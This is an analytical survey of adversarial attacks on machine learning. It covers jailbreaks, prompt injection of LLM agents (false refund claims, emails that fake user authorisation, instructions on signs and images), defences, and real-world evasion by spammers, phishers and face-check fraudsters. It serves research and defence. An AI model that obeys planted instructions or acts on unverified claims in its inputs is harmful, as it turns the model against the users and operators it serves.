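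The same measure predicted how well attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly. This suggests that models identify the source of a text largely by its style, which an attacker controls. The four models were mid-sized, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether the finding holds for larger ones.

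### Are jailbreaks adversarial examples in another medium?

Wang and Luan describe a jailbreak as an adversarial input that gets past a model's safety mechanisms. This is correct under the broad definition of an adversarial example.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find a string of characters that they could add to a forbidden request. The search favoured strings that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting strings looked like gibberish to a person. The method closely resembled the one used on images, which also starts with a fixed input and searches for an addition that increases a chosen score.

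The method turned out to suit text much less well than images. *SoK* writes the attacker's problem as finding the text x that achieves

max Pr[ Judge(R, O) = true ]

where R is the model's response, O is what the attacker wants, and Judge decides whether the response delivers it. The formula has no original input and no ε, and only the length of x is limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, far too many to try.

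Searching for an adversarial string is hard mainly because words can't be changed in small steps, not because there are so many possible strings. A tiny CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions within a budget of 8/255, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, yet computers routinely find harmful ones. Pixel values change almost smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which direction increases the error and take a small step that way. Rando and colleagues describe the search over text, where this isn't possible, as extremely inefficient and close to random. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the strings also often fail on models other than the one the attacker used to find them, whereas their own persuasive emails worked well across models.

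The strongest attacks now look like manipulation and very little like a perturbation. According to Rando and colleagues, the best jailbreaks often come from human experts, who use role-play, long conversations and persuasion. People may not keep that lead, since a language model wrote the emails that fooled Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant.

Attacks on language models are also harder to score than attacks on image classifiers. A computer can check whether a label is wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so testers usually ask another language model to judge the replies. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these evaluations. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters output in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever the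 judge fails. People without expert knowledge also have trouble telling whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Companies change their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must label every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. They also consider the view that the field has become more ambitious, since researchers could have defined an ε for text, such as a fixed number of added words, but mostly chose to study attackers without artificial limits.

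That choice makes the research more realistic but its results harder to compare. A jailbreak can fairly be called an "adversarial example", but calling it that doesn't give researchers the tools that made the problem measurable for images. Developers can train a model against known jailbreaks, as they can with adversarial images, but they have no defined set of possible attacks to cover.

Prompt injection is somewhat easier to score because the attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a tester can check whether it happened. Zhang and colleagues use ordinary code to read the refund amount from the agent's log, and need a model as judge only for free text. They found it harder to decide what counts as an attack. Two reviewers checked each of 111 proposed cases and agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the outcome would be harmful and possible to score. They agreed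 only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision or named the record that settled it. The final benchmark kept 90 cases.

### Is prompt injection a flaw of system design?

David C prefers to see prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, an old term in computer security. A deputy is a program with powers that the person talking to it lacks, and it becomes confused when that person gets it to use those powers on their behalf. The marketplace's email assistant from the first section is such a deputy, since it can issue refunds and the strangers who write to it cannot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) uses the same term, and attributes the problem to models settling conflicting instructions by learned habit, where other software has hard rules.

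Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He therefore recommends designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. Drawing on an online exchange between Simon Willison and another developer, he suggests that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. He also recommends fixed safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and logs detailed enough to show failed attempts, because attackers will probably need several tries to get the wording right. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

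OpenAI has come to a similar view. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will deceive the worker. A separate check in ChatGPT looks for cases where the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to an outside party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. But OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because training makes the model refuse. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is a reason to think the model's behaviour still matters. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that a robust defence needs models that can identify who is speaking.

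The false refund is a harder case for the system-design view because the buyer gives no order. Zhang and colleagues define an injection as planted text meant to influence a decision that the text's author has no right to make, whether by a command or a false statement. They tested seven defences on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. None of the five was the strongest model available at the time. A defence that finds and deletes suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks that openly stated the desired result to 2.4%, but attacks that made a false claim about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

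A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, and how, reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent needs the refund tool to do its job, and the only thing wrong is the refund amount, which the agent has to look up while it works.

Limiting the assistant to a buyer's privileges once it has read a buyer's evidence would stop this attack, but buyers can't issue refunds, so honest customers wouldn't get them either. A better safeguard would be a line of ordinary code that rejects any refund larger than the order record allows, which works here because the record is trustworthy.

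Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an assistant that cannot tell whether a claim in its input is true. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The assistant sees the same text whether the approval is real or the sender made it up, so any rule it follows must pay with the same probability, q, in both cases. It therefore wrongly refuses an approved request with probability 1 − q and wrongly pays an unapproved one with probability q. These error rates add up to 1, so a rule that reduces one must raise the other by the same amount.

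The only solution is to get more evidence, for example by asking the head of department or checking a digital signature. The paper acknowledges that the argument doesn't prove every system will face such a pair of worlds. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the agent always had something it could check, so the models could in principle have avoided their failures.

Training a model to distrust outside text did not help in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed that the user had permitted a reply, the ordinary model sent a reply 54.0% of the time and SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time. When the email made no such claim, the ordinary model still replied 49.8% of the time and SecAlign 85.1%, so most of the failure came from misjudging what the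 user had authorised. Neither model sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections written for a public competition.

The system-design view is the better guide to building a product because it limits the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It also treats the problem as broader than separating instructions from data. False data can still mislead a model that keeps the two apart, just as a clerk who knows that an invoice is not an order from the boss can still pay a fake one.

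### Pictures that carry instructions

Many models now accept images along with text and can read the words in them, so a sign, poster or screenshot can carry a prompt injection. Attackers can also use pixel patterns that contain no words and are optimised by the same kind of calculation as an ordinary adversarial image. *SoK* treats an instruction in an image as a text attack delivered by another route, and leaves pixel patterns without readable words out of its classification.

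To optimise pixels, an attacker generally needs the model's internals or a stand-in model, and often control of the image file, whereas an attack with readable words needs only a place where the camera will see them. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches and reports that readable text has advantages on large models and takes little computation. People can see the words too, but passers-by may take them for an advertisement or graffiti.

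The attacker's role matters for images as it does for text. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) mentions users who turn a forbidden request into a picture to get it past a model's safety training, which is a jailbreak. Words that a stranger puts up in the street are an indirect injection. The same paper studies wearable cameras, where a misleading sign could affect where the wearer walks, and notes that most research so far has used digital images. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) considers a driving agent that reads an instruction on a sticker attached to a stop sign. The agent may recognise the stop sign correctly and still do what the sticker says, whereas the stickers in the previous section made a classifier misread the sign itself.

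The evidence in these studies for attacks that use readable words comes from laboratory tests, though some of it involves physical objects. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, SceneTAP, that matched the font, style and position of its text to the surroundings. The attack still worked after the researchers printed the text and photographed it again.

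Optimised pixels have reached the next grade of evidence, a demonstration on deployed products, only for changing what a model reports seeing. In the example from the previous section, three commercial chatbots described an altered image of a panda as a dog, but the image did not give them an order. *Devil in the Lens* also cites work in which optimised patches steered a model towards a response the attacker chose, which is laboratory evidence.

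## Do real attackers have the access and motive that research assumes?

Standard tests of image classifiers give the attacker full knowledge of the model, and black-box tests often allow hundreds of queries. To compare these assumptions with practice, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on machine learning in industry, recruited between April and July 2023. Each respondent picked one project and reported what an outsider could see, change or submit.

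### How much access outsiders have

About 11 respondents (4.1%) described a system open to white-box evasion by outsiders. Evasion means getting a trained model to misclassify an input. Far more, 34.6%, described a system open to black-box evasion. These percentages measure only access. Nobody attacked the systems, and some might have resisted an attack.

Grosse and colleagues also asked survey respondents how many queries an outsider could make. They compared the answers with the minimum number of queries needed for each of 11 published black-box attacks.

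| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% suggests. In total, 24.1% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries could work on the systems of up to another 20.3%.

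A ban on queries doesn't rule out a transfer attack if the system still processes inputs from outsiders. Of the respondents, 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no results. An attacker in that position has to develop the attack on a substitute model, and may be able to guess a good one, since 48.1% of respondents had built on another organisation's model.

The figures are rough. A quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four main questions about access, and the researchers put the margin of error at about six percentage points. Answers to similar questions also differed. While 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model, only 36.5% said the number of possible queries was zero. Respondents could report only the access routes they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. A company can also change its query limit at any time.

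### Chat services and downloadable models

The survey came before most companies had put language models into products, and it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its numbers are a poor guide to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Anyone with an account has black-box access to a public chat service, and anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are published. Companies build products on these open models, so an attacker may have an exact copy of one component of a product without breaking in. In 2023, the typical system in the survey allowed outsiders a few queries or none. A jailbreaker in 2026 can choose between a closed model that allows many queries and an open model whose weights are public.

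An attacker with this much access can use the optimised attacks in the research literature. Their motive for doing so depends on what other methods would work.

### Case studies from real systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simpler methods than computing gradients. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would raise or lower the model's error, and an attacker normally needs access to the model's internals to compute it exactly. The title grew out of a July 2022 seminar where, Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in a 2023 talk, people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The paper's main evidence is three case studies.

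According to one insider's account, Facebook's defences against spam have four layers, which check in turn for automated activity, illegitimate access such as fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour, and forbidden content. The classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the last layer. A spammer who gets blocked typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get a different response to the same post next time. Someone who uploads hundreds of test images in quick succession, as many black-box methods require, is likely to trigger the automation check first. The account explains why the attack is hard, but gives no figures for how often the layers fail.

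The second case study examines what attackers did, using records from a security company's commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real firm's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs, and for the 40 most imitated web domains it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples, going through 4,600 in total. These pages used tricks that phishers have known for decades. Of the 100, 25 showed the imitated company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and some left the logo out.

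None of the 100 pages appeared to have been made using gradient calculations. The sample is good evidence that real attackers try to fool image classifiers and that many use simple methods, but it is weaker evidence that none use optimised attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A fully successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that the only way to be certain how someone made a page is to ask them.

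The third case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not its workings. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the organisers ranked them in that order.

The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two specialists from the security company Kaspersky who made their last submission on day 42. The team that used 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The team that used nearly 10,000 queries had probably automated the work and spent little human effort on it. Apruzzese and colleagues use these differences to argue that a query count is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

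The competition is weaker evidence that skilled attackers prefer to work by hand. The Kaspersky team had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, a standard research method that takes many queries. They dropped this plan when they saw that the leaders had used only a few hundred queries. They also held back to watch their rivals, so 42 days overstates their effort. A criminal who didn't have to minimise queries might have stuck to the original plan.

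### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade detection. One in five experimented on a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned costs. Apruzzese and colleagues later added that only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and that none of the three included people's time.

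They want every threat model to include the attacker's and the defender's costs. A designer would first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker stands to gain with the money, time and expertise the attack would take. The designer would then combine that likelihood with the probable damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth building if it costs much less than the loss it prevents. Later sections cover formal schemes for scoring an attack's cost and the skill it takes.

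Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the main expense in such an attack is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why his team should prioritise this threat when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors.

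Microsoft's experience with language models is similar. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the company's red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

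In one test, a model that usually refused harmful text requests often complied when the same sort of request appeared as words in an image. In another, testers combined several manually written prompt injections to extract private user data from a product. Attacking the model alone would not have been enough, because the data had to be reached through the software around it.

Professional testers carried out these demonstrations, so they show what works but not what criminals do. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely largely on Apruzzese and colleagues for the habits of real attackers, and slightly overstate their result. They say the 100 phishing pages evaded the detector, but the original study established only that the detector could not classify them confidently. Bullwinkel and colleagues add one observation about outsiders, that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more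 widely than optimised strings.

### Why few companies defend against these attacks

Companies' lack of interest in defences is further evidence of low risk only if they have weighed the danger and found it small. Berlin's team seems to have done that, but many others haven't. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what kept them from protecting their models. Almost none had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, or even considered doing so, and none reported monitoring a model for them once it was in use.

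The interviews point to several causes. People learned what their projects and employers required, which almost never included attacks on machine learning, and most material on these attacks was in research papers. Some believed that machine learning and security were separate fields. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the security and machine-learning teams rarely talked. Few defences were ready to use in a product.

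Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing website and did not set out to measure how common each problem was, so the findings shouldn't be read as industry-wide percentages. They still undermine the argument that the risk must be low if teams take no action, since some teams have never assessed the threat.

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few companies may be monitoring for attacks, and a company that detects one may prefer to keep it quiet. Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents how easily they would detect an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

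Apruzzese and colleagues provide evidence that simple attacks are common. The stronger claim in their title, that real attackers don't use optimised attacks, is plausible but unproven. They acknowledge this at the end of the paper, where they write that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients" and admit that nobody can yet prove it.

### Does a company need a robust model?

In the 2025 conference paper *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications have no immediate need for a model that resists adversarial attacks. Such models cost far more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company that is rarely attacked would accept both drawbacks for protection it seldom uses.

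They support this with a break-even calculation. Suppose the ordinary model is right with probability A, and the robust one with probability A − z, where z is the accuracy that robustness costs. A share p of inputs are attacks. To favour the robust model, assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles everything else. Leaving training costs aside, the two models do equally well when

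cₐ · p · (A − z) = cₙ · (1 − p) · z

cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack, and cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error. The left side is the cost the robust model avoids by resisting attacks, and the right side is the cost it adds through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the two error costs are equal, this reduces to z = A · p. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

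Real robust models lose much more accuracy than that, about 12 percentage points in the ImageNet results that Bunzel collected. With those results and equal costs, attacks would have to make up about 16% of all inputs before the robust model became the better choice.

Raff and colleagues accept that different errors rarely cost the same, and this changes the answer. A lender that approves a bad loan by mistake may recover some of the money through the courts, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach. If making a 95% accurate model robust lowers its accuracy by five points, and all errors cost the same, the robust version pays off once about one input in 19 is an attack. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, one in about 1,800 is enough. The formula is sound, but a company needs to know p and cₐ to use it, and the paper's estimates of these for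 each type of attack are based on judgement.

Raff and colleagues recommend making attacks rarer or less useful by other means. A company can require a credit card to query the model, or retrain the model regularly so that attacks prepared on the old version may stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate a rough upper limit on p, the frequency of attacks. Raff and colleagues also cite research in which attackers with realistic, incomplete knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time, compared with every time under white-box conditions.

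Researchers make exceptions for some targets whose attackers have more access or motive. Antivirus software runs on customers' own computers, where an attacker can take as long as needed to study it, and in one such case they consider robust methods among the few workable remedies. Governments face hostile states with the resources to try every method, and a successful attack on a bank can bring a large reward. Companies that supply models to many others are also a risk, because one weakness can expose all their customers.

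Raff and colleagues also give the best reply to their own main argument. Attackers take the easiest route, and ordinary security work gradually closes the easy ones. If a company improves everything except its model's resistance to attack, the model will eventually become the weakest point. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Their claim of "no immediate need" depends on present costs, which can change faster than a company can replace its models.

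### Will simple attacks remain the norm?

An optimised attack was already the easier route in at least one deployed product. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail scans attachments. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail used a small model called Magika to help identify each file's type and send it to the right specialist scanner. Google had published Magika, and the production version had the same weights, so anyone could get white-box access to it.

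Researchers made small changes to malicious files so that Magika, which identifies file types, mistook their type and sent them to the wrong scanner. This is easier than disguising malware from a specialist scanner, which takes skill and a lot of work. Changing a handful of bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and some of the files got past Gmail's whole detection system. The team had Google's permission and sent malware only to themselves. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing several times as many bytes.

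This attack succeeded at the system level against a deployed product, though criminals did not carry it out. Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. They disagree with Apruzzese and colleagues mainly about what to expect when the model is public and the alternatives to gradients take a lot of work.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether real attackers have the access and motive that research assumes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't inspect or query those systems, or change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. These are good reasons, but the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what attackers actually do and adds no new observations.

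Automation is the main reason to expect more attackers to use optimised methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started with more than 30 published attack methods and devised better ones in laboratory tests on downloadable language models. If engineering is the expensive part of an attack, as Berlin said in 2022, software that does the engineering removes much of attackers' reason to avoid optimised methods. They would still need access to the target's internals or a good substitute model.

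But automation makes simple attacks easier too. The machine-written emails that fooled Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant needed no gradients. Attackers will switch to optimised methods only if those become easier relative to simple ones, or if simple ones stop working. Neither seems likely soon for closed chat services, since plain language works well and the internals are secret. A published model that serves as a filter is a more promising target, because an attacker can keep practising on an exact copy until the attack works, and only then try it on the real system.

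## Which attacks on image models have been used in practice?

The best measurements of these attacks come from illicit advertising. In 2018, advertisers on the Chinese discussion forum Baidu Tieba and microblogging site Sina Weibo were posting sexually explicit pictures with contact details for pornographic apps, gambling sites and other banned products. Both platforms prohibit explicit pictures, so the advertisers altered theirs to get past automatic filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (*Stealthy Porn*, 2019) collected 4,042,698 images from the two platforms and found 4,353 altered adverts, about one image in 930.

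### Finding pictures that filters miss

Pictures that get past filters are hard to count, because the obvious tool for finding them is a filter. Yuan and colleagues instead looked for things an advertiser can't remove, since an advert needs a phone number, account name, link or QR code, and enough of the picture left visible to attract customers. Their software kept only pictures with text or a QR code, found each person in them, and ran a new classifier on those regions alone, so that alterations elsewhere in the picture interfered less. It then sent every suspect picture to four existing detectors, made by Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counted it as an altered advert only if at least one of them had passed it.

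In a trial on 250 altered adverts and 250 other pictures from the same platforms, the software detected 212 of the adverts and wrongly flagged 21 of the other pictures. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag more than 300,000 of four million ordinary pictures, so the final count of 4,353 adverts is very unlikely to be its raw output. The paper calls these adverts "confirmed", which suggests that people removed the false alarms.

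Each detector on its own caught only 28.5% to 39.7% of the adverts, and 35.6% of the adverts got past all four. It is tempting to read 35.6% as the advertisers' success rate, but the way Yuan and colleagues selected the pictures rules this out. If all four detectors caught an advert, the study left it out, so the most complete failures are missing from the total. The share of all attempts that beat every detector would be

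1,550 / (4,353 + c)

where 1,550 is roughly 35.6% of 4,353, and c is the number of altered adverts that all four detectors caught. Nobody knows c. If it was also 4,353, the share falls to 17.8%.

Adverts that the platforms deleted before the researchers could download them are missing too, which probably makes the advertisers look more successful than they were. Adverts that fooled the researchers' own software are also missing, which has the opposite effect.

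The adverts were online when the researchers found them, so the adverts had passed the platforms' checks at least for a while. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted them, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The study is good evidence that real attackers tried to fool image models and sometimes succeeded. It doesn't measure how many people bought anything or came to harm because of the adverts.

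### Alterations that anyone could see

The advertisers did not try to hide their changes from people. Almost half the pictures (48.9%) had added visual noise, 34.8% had something covering part of the image, and 816 combined at least three kinds of alteration. The advertisers only needed viewers to recognize what the pictures showed, and viewers still could.

Yuan and colleagues also searched all the adverts for images that had beaten all four detectors with a nearly invisible change, and found none. To check that their software could catch such images, they made 200 optimised adversarial examples against Yahoo's detector. The detector missed all 200, but their software caught 196. This is stronger evidence than the 100 phishing pages in the previous section, because that sample excluded any page that had completely fooled the detector. However, the search covered only one trade on two platforms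 in 2018.

One campaign posted 1,325 of the adverts through 1,314 accounts, and 1,238 of them were versions of a single picture. The advertisers evidently concentrated on producing many variants, which fits Berlin's remark that variety is the part of an attack that takes the most effort. They also distorted their QR codes. Of 1,430 codes, 595 were unreadable to a common open-source scanner but still worked in WeChat, the messaging app that customers would use.

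A smaller search on Twitter found six such adverts in about 80,000 images, a rate roughly 14 times lower. Yuan and colleagues think the difference comes from China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to alter their pictures.

### What researchers have measured since

Later work confirms that the practice is widespread. Google researchers report that attackers alter prohibited images "daily and at scale". In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) built a test from 22 kinds of alteration, similar to ones they had seen people use against Google's filters. They give no figures for how often attackers use each kind or how often they succeed. Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not help against these larger alterations, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that progress against small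 pixel changes doesn't carry over to the attacks that platforms face.

Phishing provides the largest collection of images made by real attackers. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven research detectors on 451,514 phishing pages they gathered from July 2021 to July 2023. These detectors compare a page's appearance with that of the genuine site, and several did much worse than in their original tests. The team examined 6,000 phishing pages the detectors had missed and found some with recoloured logos or no logo.

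Not every miss was due to deliberate evasion. Some detectors relied on fixed lists of logos, which go out of date when a company changes its branding, and a phisher might leave out a logo through carelessness. The phishers also weren't facing these detectors. The study shows what real phishing pages look like and how laboratory systems handle them, but provides less evidence about the products that protect users.

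In *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that 90% of posts promoting illicit goods were still up two months after posting, and they name evasion as the likely reason. The figure doesn't show how many of these posts contained altered pictures. In laboratory tests for *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found that simple visible changes still get some prohibited pictures past current moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, though success rates vary widely.

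### Image spam and copyright evasion

Email spammers began putting their messages in pictures because filters read only text. People on social networks now do the same with abuse and illicit advertising. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) draws on 5,000 real toxic items from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba and describes users who post screenshots of text, usually with interference added.

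Attackers who post text as a plain screenshot to evade a platform's filter may not be fooling any model, because the filter may check only typed text. The screenshot becomes an adversarial example when the platform also reads text in images and the attacker distorts the letters so that the software misreads them.

Copyright evasion is less well documented. Stimberg and colleagues list pirated material among the content that image classifiers have to keep off platforms, and Gilmer and colleagues describe one example, boxing pirates who alter their copies to fool the matching software. Neither source measures how many altered copies get through or how much money the owners lose, so the evidence shows only that real attackers have attempted it.

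### Fraud against face checks

Banks and governments often check identity by asking for a live picture of the user's face. A fraudster can hold up or wear something misleading, such as a mask, or use software to replace the camera's feed with a video. A mask is an adversarial example because it causes the model to misclassify the camera's image. Replacing the feed works when the software does not verify that the picture came from the camera. Even a perfect face-matching model would accept a flawless recording of the right person supplied this way.

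News reports rarely make this distinction, and some specialists don't either. In China, two fraudsters beat a government face check to issue fake tax invoices. They bought photographs on a black market and animated them so that the faces nodded and blinked, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. The movements would help against a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* adds that they presented the video through a virtual camera, an app that replaces the feed from the phone's camera.

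MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, nevertheless cites the case as an "adversarial attack" that caused losses of over $77 million. The amount is also doubtful, because South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, which is not the same as the money lost.

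The man with the wigs, from the first section, is a better example of harm through the model's input, though the error wasn't in the face matching. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, according to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The state approved dozens of them and paid him at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

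According to MITRE, he put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The face comparison correctly matched the selfie to the licence photograph, so even an error-free face matcher would have let him through. The system failed by accepting the forged licence.

Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy* describes one of several recent cases from Brazil, in which police arrested a man they accused of taping large photographs of victims' faces to a dummy, opening their banking apps and taking out loans. If the accusation is right, a crude object was enough to pass the apps' face checks. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Fighting fraud in biometric systems is a game of cat and mouse* (2026) also lists rubber face masks among criminals' tools.

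In May 2025, Brazil's Federal Police carried out an operation against a group that had simulated other people's faces to take over accounts on gov.br, the government's online platform. Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no GOV.BR* reports five arrest warrants and 16 search and seizure warrants. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025), apparently covering the same case, describes artificial blinks, smiles and head turns that got past the liveness check. The fraudsters withdrew the real beneficiaries' money and took out loans in their names.

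A second Brazilian group used deepfake faces to get past telecom companies' security, take over victims' phone lines and reach their financial accounts, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026). It is unclear from these reports how the deepfakes reached the security systems. The attackers could have held a screen showing the deepfake up to the camera, which would be a false input, or sent it through a virtual camera, which would replace the feed.

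OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026) describes fraudsters who, instead of faking faces, use face-comparison software to search for lookalikes and exploit the resemblance to pass identity checks. Like the test-set attack in the second section, this relies on a mistake the model already makes. The summary is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because the OECD's monitor writes its summaries by machine and this one relies on Serasa Experian, which sells fraud prevention.

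In 2020, MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern that they had optimised using a stand-in model they trained. In a Microsoft test that year, changes too small for people to notice fooled a new product. The catalogue labels both tests as exercises.

| Case | What reached the model | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wigs and forged licences, US | Real selfie and forged document | Confirmed harm |
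| Fake tax invoices, China | Video that replaced the camera feed | Confirmed harm, of uncertain size |
| Photographs on a dummy, Brazil | Real object in front of the camera | Attempted by real attackers, according to police |
| Gov.br accounts, Brazil, 2025 | Simulated face, by an unconfirmed route | Attempted by real attackers, with reported losses |
| Telecom checks, Brazil, 2026 | Deepfake face, by an unconfirmed route | Attempted by real attackers, with reported losses |
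| Lookalikes, Brazil, 2026 | Resembling faces, with no alteration | Attempted by real attackers |
| Printed pattern, MITRE, 2020 | Real object in front of the camera | Shown on a deployed product |

Companies that sell identity checks also run tests of this kind. In a case study that MITRE published in December 2025, testers at the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping tools and a virtual camera to replace the camera feed and pass identity checks under a false name. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, notes that they did this in a test environment, so the case is laboratory evidence.

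### Age checks

Some UK teenagers have used a fake moustache or a video filter to fool models that estimate age from a picture of the face. Britain's Online Safety Act requires many websites to check that users are old enough, and some use these models to do it. CaraComp's *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026) reports that about a third of UK teenagers have got past an age check, but most of them used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, or found sites that don't check age.

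Only the last group attacked a model. A moustache is a crude false input. A filter that changes the picture before the age check receives it is closer to a replaced feed. The headline figure combines these methods with VPNs, so it greatly overstates how often teenagers fool the face scan. CaraComp sells face recognition, so it has an interest in the subject.

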